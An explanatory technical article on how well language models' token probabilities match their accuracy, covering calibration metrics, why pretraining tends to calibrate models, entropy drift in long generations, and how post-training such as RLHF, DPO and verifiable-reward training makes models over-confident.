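# Over-confidence and under-confidence in the token probabilities of language models, and their effect on logit-based uncertainty scores

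## Logits, probabilities and what it means to be calibrated

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and at every step it gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Engineers also use these probabilities to compute a score meant to indicate how likely an answer is to be correct, so that software can flag a doubtful answer or pass it to a person. Such logit-based uncertainty scores take little extra computation, because the model already produces the probabilities when it generates text.

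Logit-based uncertainty scores can mislead in two ways. A model sometimes assigns nearly all of the probability to a wrong answer, and it sometimes assigns a correct answer only a small share, or barely more than the next most likely answer. How often each error occurs, and how much it distorts a score, depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy.

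Measuring calibration requires a model's output probabilities, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters are public. The developers of the best-known systems seldom report calibration themselves. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

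### From logits to probabilities

For each candidate token the last layer of the network outputs a logit, an unnormalised number that can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which is 1 for now. If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 1, the exponentials of the logits are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, which add up to 0.99 because of rounding.

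Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The ratio of two probabilities is $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$, so at $T = 1$ a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is 7.4 times as probable, and logits of 104, 102 and 101 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1. Each probability is therefore relative to the other candidates. The probabilities add up to 1 even when every candidate is poor, so a token can get 0.84 merely because the other tokens have lower logits.

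A temperature of 2 halves every logit before the softmax, so the same three tokens get probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits, and the first token's probability rises to 0.98. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the top probability approaches $1/K$ as the temperature grows and 1 as it falls towards zero. Changing the temperature doesn't change which token is most probable. Most users know temperature as a setting that controls how varied generated text is, but researchers also fit it to data to correct over-confident probabilities.

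An answer usually runs to more than one token. Each token has a probability given the prompt $x$ and the tokens already written, and the probability of the whole answer $y$ is the product of these:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give a sequence probability of 0.68. Because every factor is at most 1, the product cannot rise as the answer gets longer, and twenty tokens at 0.95 each give only 0.36. Many researchers therefore take the $n$-th root of the product for an answer of $n$ tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.95 for the twenty-token answer. The length-normalised number is easier to compare across answers, but it is not the probability of any event. Software usually stores the logarithms of the probabilities, called logprobs, and adds these instead of multiplying the probabilities.

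### Next string, correct answer, stated confidence

The softmax gives the probability that a certain string comes next, which can differ widely from the probability that an answer is correct, the quantity a user needs when deciding whether to trust it. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a biased coin to show why. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that completes a sentence about the toss in the style of its training text should give "heads" the same share that writers do, and that share doesn't match how often coins land heads. A model that tries to predict the toss as accurately as possible should put all of its probability on heads, since heads is always the better guess. A model should output 60% only when asked for the chance of heads, and it should state that figure in the text of its reply.

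Wording can also make an answer's token probability differ from the chance that the answer is correct. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that the log-probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-3 apply to particular ways of expressing a claim, so each paraphrase may have a low probability if there are many of them. Questions with several right answers have the same effect. One of their arithmetic tasks was to name any prime below 208. There are 46 such primes, so a model that spread its probability evenly over them would give each about 0.02, even though it was certain to answer correctly. On their set of questions with multiple answers, GPT-3's median accuracy was 65%, far above the probabilities it gave its answers.

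The token probability of a fixed answer depends on the text that precedes it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured this effect in five open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, released between 2024 and 2026 (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B), on four sets of questions, which made 20 combinations. Each model answered under a prompt that asked for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then computed the length-normalised probability of each answer twice, once after that original prompt and once after the bare question. The average was 0.732 after the original prompt and 0.149 after the bare question. It exceeded the model's accuracy in all 20 combinations after the original prompt, and fell below accuracy in 18 after the bare question. The bare question is a slightly artificial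 context, since the model did not write the answer there, but the answers and their correctness were the same in both measurements.

A third quantity is the confidence expressed in a model's text, such as "80%" or "fairly sure". The model generates this statement like any other text, and the softmax does not make it match the token probabilities of the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that either can be well calibrated when the other is not, and they ask evaluators to specify which they tested. Chatbot users see only the statement, while token probabilities matter to people who build software on a model or study its behaviour.

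Researchers disagree about whether token probabilities should match correctness at all. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider sequence probability the natural extension of a classifier's confidence, and the only confidence signal a language model has by construction. Wagner and Abend call the expectation that probabilities match correctness a category error. They argue that a model meant to be accurate should concentrate probability on its best guess, however weak that guess is, so its output probabilities should be expected to exceed its accuracy. For example, if one birth date is the best available guess, a well-informed model and a poorly informed one should both produce it every time, so how often they produce it doesn't indicate how well founded it is. Wagner and Abend would rather have the model report a probability in its text, though they concede that current models often do this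 badly.

The argument is a good reason to expect over-confidence after certain kinds of training. Measuring calibration is still useful because people use token probabilities as confidence scores, and how well they work for that is an empirical question, whatever the model's objective was. The argument also doesn't account for all the evidence, since the answers that Kim and Kang scored after a bare question had probabilities that were mostly too low.

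### Calibration as a property of groups

Let $C$ be the confidence score of an answer. The score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $c$,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid C = c) = c$$

Guo and colleagues give the example that, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. A group of answers is over-confident when its average confidence is above its accuracy, and under-confident when it is below. Moore (2026) uses "over-confidence" in this sense in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, which reports from a preregistered study of commercially available models that confidence exceeds accuracy on average.

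None of these terms applies to a single answer. One wrong answer at 0.9 doesn't show whether a model is calibrated, since a calibrated model gets a tenth of such answers wrong. A handful of answers is still weak evidence. A calibrated model that gives ten independent answers at 0.9 will get three or more wrong about 7% of the time. Thirty errors in a hundred such answers would be strong evidence of over-confidence, because the expected number is ten and the standard deviation is three.

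The literature uses "over-confidence" and "under-confidence" inconsistently. The survey *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes over-confidence as a high score on an inaccurate prediction and under-confidence as a low score on a correct one. By that usage, even a perfectly calibrated model would be over-confident on the 10% of its answers scored at 0.9 that are wrong. A single wrong answer with a high score is better called a "confident error". Confident errors do harm, but we have to count them over many answers to tell whether a model makes more than its scores imply.

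Calibration also depends on which questions are grouped together. Suppose a model answers 90% of the geography questions on a test correctly, and 30% of an equal number of arithmetic questions. A score that is always 0.6 is perfectly calibrated on the whole test, because overall accuracy is 60%, but it is under-confident by 0.3 on geography and over-confident by 0.3 on arithmetic. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that calibration is a property of a score and a dataset together, and that any division by topic or difficulty may produce subsets on which the same score is badly calibrated. In the extreme case, where only wrong answers are selected, accuracy is zero and every score above zero looks over-confident.

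A reliability diagram shows calibration at each level of confidence. To make one, an analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 0.1, and plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate over-confidence, and points above it indicate under-confidence. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two image classifiers, a 5-layer network of an older design and a more accurate 110-layer network. The 5-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy. Their diagrams helped make calibration a standard topic in deep learning. They also note that a reliability diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may be based on very few answers.

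### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With $N$ answers in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, it is the average distance between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The absolute value in the ECE keeps over-confidence and under-confidence from cancelling out. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and another 100 at 0.4, of which 60 are correct. Average confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.65, so the difference between them is zero. But the model is over-confident by 0.20 in the first group and under-confident by 0.20 in the second, so the ECE is 0.20.

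Over-confidence and under-confidence can still cancel out within a bin. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 0.81, of which 45 are correct, and 50 with confidence 0.89, of which 40 are correct. With ten equal bins, all 100 answers fall between 0.8 and 0.9, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups separate and the ECE is 0.09. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the estimate is also statistically biased, and authors rarely justify their choice of bins. These problems may matter less in practice than the choice of score. Kim and Kang compared the ECE of stated confidence with that of token probabilities. Switching to a different estimator changed the difference by at most 0.027 on average, whereas changing the text before the answer changed it by 0.287.

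Expected calibration error (ECE) does not show the direction of miscalibration. An ECE of 0.20 may come from over-confidence, under-confidence or a mixture, and finding out which requires looking at the bins, or at least comparing average confidence with average accuracy.

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

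$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when the confidence equals the true probability of being correct. If an answer is correct with probability $q$, the expected score of a confidence $c$ is $q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2$. The derivative with respect to $c$ is $2(c-q)$, which is zero only at $c = q$.

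Calibration accounts for only part of the score. If $n_k$ answers share the confidence $c_k$ and have accuracy $a_k$, and $\bar a$ is the accuracy over all $N$ answers, then

$$\mathrm{BS} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2 \;+\; \bar a(1-\bar a)$$

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second lowers the Brier score when the confidence scores sort answers into groups of different accuracy. The third depends only on overall accuracy. For the 200 answers above, the Brier score is 0.04 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.265. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.65 would lower it to 0.2275. The two confidence levels separated groups whose accuracy hardly differed, so the gain from separating them was smaller than the penalty for miscalibration.

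Because of the third term, Brier scores can't be used to directly compare the calibration of models with different accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the score to rate the stated confidence of 15 frontier models, which can be measured without access to logits. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than the benchmark's calibrated-random baseline.

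### Discrimination

Calibration concerns the level of a score. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(C^{+} = C^{-})$$

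Here $C^{+}$ is the score of the correct answer and $C^{-}$ is the score of the wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than guessing, and 1 means it is perfect. Of the 200 answers, 130 are correct and 70 are wrong, which makes 9,100 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 2,800 pairs and the same score in 4,500, so the AUROC is 0.55.

Calibration and discrimination can differ widely, as two artificial scores show for a model that answers 60% of its questions correctly. The first score assigns 0.6 to every answer. The second assigns 0.99 to each correct answer and 0.95 to each wrong one, which no real score could do without knowing which answers are correct. The table compares both with the earlier example, using ten equal bins for the ECE.

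| Score | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (70% correct) and 0.4 (60% correct) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.265 | 0.55 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 if correct, 0.95 if wrong | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.361 | 1 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but gives every answer the same value. The third score separates every correct answer from every wrong one, but it is over-confident by 0.37 and has the worst Brier score of the three. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after written reasoning, reports all three measures.

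Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC, which measures discrimination, as harder to interpret and less useful in deployment, since a user who reads "0.97" needs to know how likely the answer is to be correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives more weight to discrimination. It simulates a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71, about the average in the literature it reviews. In that simulation, withholding enough low-scoring answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also withheld 52% of the correct answers.

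Changing a score's values can repair only one of the two defects, which favours the second view, at least where labelled data are available. Someone with a sample of answers known to be right or wrong could repair the third score in the table by replacing 0.99 with 1 and 0.95 with 0. No such replacement would help the constant score, because it contains no information about which answers are wrong.

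Real scores show the same separation in a milder form. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the token probabilities had an average ECE of 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the prompt that had produced the answer. But the probabilities changed from mostly too low to too high, and their AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The confidence the models stated in words for the same answers had a worse ECE than either, 0.433, and an AUROC in between, 0.702.

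## Why pretraining tends to calibrate next-token probabilities, and where that stops

Kim and Kang tested only instruction-tuned models. Base models, trained only to predict text, are usually better calibrated on short answers. The pretraining loss penalises probabilities that are too high or too low, even though calibration is not an explicit goal.

### What cross-entropy rewards

At each position in the training text, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average of these losses is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower it.

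Suppose that in a large set of contexts a model gives its top token a probability of 0.7, and this token comes next only 60% of the time. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the expected loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696$$

Lowering the probability to 0.6 cuts the loss to 0.673 nats, but lowering it further to 0.5 raises the loss to 0.693. In general, if the token comes next with frequency $q$ and the model gives it probability $c$, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to $c$ is $(c-q)/(c(1-c))$. This is negative below $q$ and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at $c = q$. Cross-entropy is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it penalises extreme confidence more heavily. At a probability of 0.99 the expected loss in the example is 1.848 nats, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

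The argument for calibration applies to loss on new text, but a model can also lower its training loss by memorising examples, which makes it over-confident on examples it has not seen. This may explain why the 110-layer image classifier tested by Guo and colleagues was over-confident, even though it too was trained to minimise cross-entropy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference between language models and image classifiers to training practice. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers watch the error rate and often continue after the held-out loss starts to rise.

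Cross-entropy also rewards a match with the text, whether or not the text is true. If most writers repeat a misconception, a model that repeats it equally often has the lowest loss. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect their results to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### From tokens to meanings

In a multiple-choice test a single letter can be the whole answer, so calibration of the next token is calibration of the answer. Open questions bring back the problem of paraphrases, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" both answer "What is the capital of France?" Nakkiran and colleagues therefore group all strings with the same meaning. If the function $B$ assigns each answer $y$ to a question $x$ to a class, the probability of class $k$ is the sum over all strings in it:

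$$\pi(k \mid x) = \sum_{y:\,B(x,y)=k} p(y \mid x)$$

The model's confidence is the probability of its most likely class, and the answer is correct if that class matches the reference answer. Ten wordings of "Paris" with a probability of 0.07 each would give a confidence of 0.7. (Semantic entropy, a well-known uncertainty score, uses the same kind of grouping.)

Pretraining does not use these classes, so it is not obvious why the model should be calibrated over them. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a miscalibrated model could reduce its loss. If a model has a confidence of 0.7 on many questions but gets only 60% of them right, its loss would fall if, on those questions, it multiplied the probability of every string in its top class by about 0.64 and then rescaled all probabilities to add up to 1. This lowers the confidence to 0.6. Because the strings within each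 class keep their relative probabilities, the loss falls by the same 0.023 nats as in the example with one token.

They call a model locally loss-optimal if no adjustment from a given family can lower its expected loss. The relevant family here multiplies the strings in the top class by $e^{\tau(v)}$, where $v$ is the confidence and $\tau$ is any function with values between −1 and 1. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if it is locally loss-optimal for this family. The proof scales the adjustment by a small number $\varepsilon$ and takes the derivative of the expected loss at $\varepsilon = 0$:

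$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(v)\,(v - a)\bigr]$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the top class is correct and 0 otherwise. For a calibrated model, the average of $a$ equals $v$ at every level of confidence, so the derivative is zero for every $\tau$. Since the loss is convex in the adjustment, no adjustment can lower a calibrated model's loss. If the model is miscalibrated at some level, a $\tau$ that acts only at that level gives a nonzero derivative, and a small step in the right direction lowers the loss.

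The rest of the argument is less secure because Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment that would lower the loss. They take this assumption from earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues, who proved a related result about networks that reach the lowest training loss possible for their size. It is weaker than assuming that the model is the best possible, but it still requires training to find small improvements. An approximate version of the theorem implies that if no such adjustment can save more than 0.02 nats per answer, the calibration error is at most 0.10.

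It also has to be easy for the model to make the adjustment one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as an answer, the model must change the probabilities of its first token, before it has written any answer. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the new probability of a token is proportional to its old probability times

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

where $g$ is the chance that the answer will end up in the top class if this token comes next. Suppose the first token can be "Paris" (probability 0.4, $g = 1$), "It" (0.5, $g = 0.6$) or "Rome" (0.1, $g = 0$), which gives a confidence of 0.7 in Paris. With $e^\tau = 0.64$, the three probabilities become about 0.34, 0.52 and 0.13. "It" gains slightly, although most of its continuations lead to Paris, and the same rule applied to the later tokens brings the overall confidence down to 0.6.

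The model therefore needs $g$, so it has to predict what its finished answer will mean. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit on top of the model could make the adjustment if $g$ were available, but not that training would produce such a circuit. Their overall claim, which they call heuristic, is that a base model will be calibrated over meanings if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct.

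Three predictions follow. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning and other post-training without a cross-entropy loss may break calibration, because the theorem no longer applies. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, may also break calibration, because the model usually can't predict the final answer to a hard problem before working through the steps.

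### Tests on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on base and post-trained models released between 2023 and 2025, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition maths), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (difficult factual questions). Five worked examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for the maths questions only, after a chain of thought. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations and measured calibration in each with a smoothed version of the ECE.

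Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. A full sentence can be worded in many more ways than a single word, so this result supports the idea that calibration applies to meanings. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were better calibrated. The two findings are compatible because the studies measured confidence differently.

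Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of these were over-confident. A comparison within one family helps to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The 2023 base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version fine-tuned on example conversations with a cross-entropy loss. Calibration became much worse after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from a single family, and the post-trained models in the wider comparison differ from their base versions in many other ways.

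An over-confident model's calibration error can be at most 1 minus its accuracy, so the limit is higher for models that answer fewer questions correctly. A model reaches this limit if it gives the same answer all 50 times it is asked each question, because its confidence is then 1 on every question.

With chain-of-thought, base models were under-confident on both sets of maths questions, while post-trained models were under-confident on GSM8K and over-confident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The under-confidence on GSM8K arises because the most common answer is almost always correct but often makes up only a modest share of the samples. Suppose that for every question, 30 of the 50 samples give the correct answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones. Choosing the most common answer is then 100% accurate, but the confidence in it is only 60%. The same confidence would be perfectly calibrated for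 a user who takes one sample at random, because that sample would be correct 60% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested directly whether models could predict their own answers. They added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained it to match the model's own spread of final answers to GSM8K questions, right or wrong, without reasoning first. Where the adapter matched that spread closely, the original model was well calibrated. This is fairly good evidence for the proposed mechanism, but there were only 15 combinations of model and answer style. All the combinations with a poor match and a high calibration error used chain-of-thought, except the smallest model answering in sentences. The correlation therefore depends heavily on the contrast between reasoning and direct answers, and other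 differences between the two could also produce it.

### How entropy drifts in long texts

The argument that pretraining tends to calibrate next-token probabilities assumes that the preceding text resembles the training data. In training, the model predicts each token from text that people wrote. When it generates a long passage, it conditions on its own earlier tokens, and small errors can lead to contexts that were rare in training.

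Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured the effect by comparing a model's log loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of a human text, with its entropy, which is the same average over tokens the model generates itself. If the model's probabilities were correct, the two would be equal in expectation, and a model for which they are equal is called entropy-calibrated. Entropy above the log loss means that the model spreads its probability too widely, a form of under-confidence, and its text tends to become incoherent. When entropy is below the log loss, the text tends to become repetitive.

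They tested base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters from four families released in 2023 and 2024: Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. Across 5,000 examples of each kind, the log loss on the human continuation stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end. The entropy of the generated text rose above that loss, and the gap widened with length. An earlier bound by Braverman and colleagues allows the gap at step $t$ to grow roughly with $\sqrt{t}$, even if the model predicts each single token well.

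Larger models were only slightly better calibrated on prose. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law relating calibration error to model size. For the two older families, the exponent was about 0 on prose and −0.2 on code. For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, it was about −0.13 on prose and −0.35 on code. With the newer exponents, halving the error would require a model about 200 times as large for prose and about 7 times as large for code.

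Cao and colleagues' explanation is that prose contains more rare material. In a simplified model of training, a generator goes off course whenever it produces a token that occurred only once in its training data. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing such a token scales as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$, where $m$ is the number of training tokens. The programming solutions had an $\alpha$ of 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. The stories had an $\alpha$ of 1.11, which gives −0.10, and Wikipedia had an $\alpha$ of 0.92, which predicts no improvement. These predictions are close to the measured values, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relation.

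Developers usually hide the drift by lowering the temperature or by post-training. Both reduced entropy in these experiments, but both also raised the log loss on human text, and in the largest instruction-tuned models entropy fell too low. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could in principle correct the entropy without raising the log loss, if it could predict how much entropy would follow each candidate token. The procedure takes too much computation to use, because it needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

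Cao and colleagues did not check whether the statements in the generated text were true, so their results don't directly show how drift affects a confidence score. The results are still a reason to treat low probabilities late in a long text with caution, because they may reflect the text's length as well as doubt about its content. Drift might also help explain why base models' answers scatter after a chain of thought, though neither group tested this.

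### Draws with known odds

When a prompt describes a random draw and states the odds, a model's probabilities can be checked directly. For most other questions, nobody knows what probability the model should give, and researchers can only compare averages. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, used such random-draw prompts to test eight open models, each in a base and a post-trained version, and four post-trained OpenAI models. The models were released in 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. One test involves drawing a marble or another coloured object from a mixture of two colours. Another uses short stories, for example about lightning that strikes one of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. The third asks for a number drawn uniformly from a short interval.

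The post-trained models did badly. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when about 50% would have been correct. A rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option came closer to the true odds than any of the models, for both the colours and the stories.

Whether GPT-4o made a mistake depends on what token probabilities are for. Wagner and Abend's argument implies that an accurate model should give red all the probability. Lovering and colleagues present the opposite view as a normative assumption. But some of the models' probabilities are wrong on either view. With 51 purple and 98 white objects, GPT-4o-mini gave "purple" a probability of 99.8%, and it often favoured the colour that came first in the prompt, whatever the numbers were.

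The base models are harder to judge on colours and stories. They gave the two valid options together only 30% to 63% of the probability, partly because a sentence can continue in many other ways. The uniform draws are a fairer comparison because every base model gave the valid numbers at least 82% in total. The table shows the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, where 0 is perfect, and the model's entropy minus the correct entropy. A negative difference means the probabilities are too concentrated.

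| Model | Distance, base | Distance, post-trained | Entropy difference, base (bits) | Entropy difference, post-trained (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.43 | +0.34 | −0.70 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.13 | 0.22 | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.13 | 0.56 | +0.25 | −1.07 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.16 | 0.71 | +0.04 | −1.59 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.18 | 0.61 | +0.19 | −1.13 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.21 | 0.62 | +0.04 | −1.32 |
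| Gemma-2-9B | 0.14 | 0.59 | +0.34 | −1.10 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.13 | 0.59 | +0.09 | −1.14 |

All eight base models were closer to the correct distribution than their post-trained versions. On average, the post-trained versions put 66% of the probability on their most likely number, compared with 28% for the base models and a correct value of 23%. Lovering and colleagues attribute part of the base models' advantage to the small probability these models put on the valid options, but that explanation fits poorly with this test, where they measured that probability at 82% or more. A more serious complication is that the post-trained models were also instructed to produce calibrated probabilities, so the two groups differed in prompt as well as training.

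Base models had a weakness of their own, which probably comes from their training text. On the colour problems, their probabilities were further from the true odds when one of the two numbers was much more common than the other in a large sample of web text and other writing. The rank correlation between this error and the difference in frequency was between 0.55 and 0.71 for all eight models. These scores are less reliable because the models put low probability on the valid options, but the pattern fits models that learn how often a number appears in text more readily than what it implies about a draw.

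## How post-training concentrates probability on one answer

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good responses, usually on human preferences as well, and increasingly on problems whose answers a program can check. After this post-training, a model tends to give its top answer a higher probability than the base model did, but its accuracy usually rises by less than that probability. The effect varies widely in size between models, and the evidence for it is stronger for preference training than for the other stages.

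### What each stage of training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning, often called instruction tuning, trains the model to predict good responses to prompts. The loss is still cross-entropy, which favours calibration, but the responses form a small and fairly uniform set, and developers often make several passes over it, so the model can memorise part of it. The model also learns one style of answering instead of the many styles in web text, so it spreads less probability over different wordings. A model can concentrate its probability in this way and still be calibrated. For example, if every answer in a test is a single letter, a calibrated model puts nearly all of its probability on letters.

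Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use people's choices to train a reward model, a network that scores responses. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. Neither method compares the language model's probabilities with how often its answers are correct.

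Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses maths problems, programming tasks and other questions with checkable answers. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes, such a reward carries no signal about how confident the model should be. Suppose a model can't tell the questions in some group apart, and answer A is correct for 60% of them and answer B for the rest. If the model answers A with probability $p$, its expected reward is

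$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

The expected reward rises with $p$ until $p = 1$, where it is 0.6 per question, compared with 0.52 at $p = 0.6$. Cross-entropy on the same questions would be lowest at $p = 0.6$. The best policy under the correctness reward therefore has a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 60%. Wagner and Abend's argument implies this outcome for any model whose purpose is accuracy.

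In RLVR, a reply of "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) calls this incentive to guess a key limitation of RLVR. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing Kalai and colleagues, make the same criticism of most benchmarks, which also give 0 for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer.

### How a reward changes the probabilities

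RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which the training starts. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the reference. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, $Z(x)$:

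$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \ln Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. The DPO loss comes from the same formula, so the result applies to both methods.

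Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds in favour of the first answer are 1.5 to 1. Training multiplies them by $e^{2} = 7.4$, which gives 11.1 to 1, or a probability of 0.92. Training does not change how often the first answer is correct. If it is correct on 60% of such questions, the reference model was calibrated and the trained model is over-confident by 0.32. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the trained model's probability would be 0.99997.

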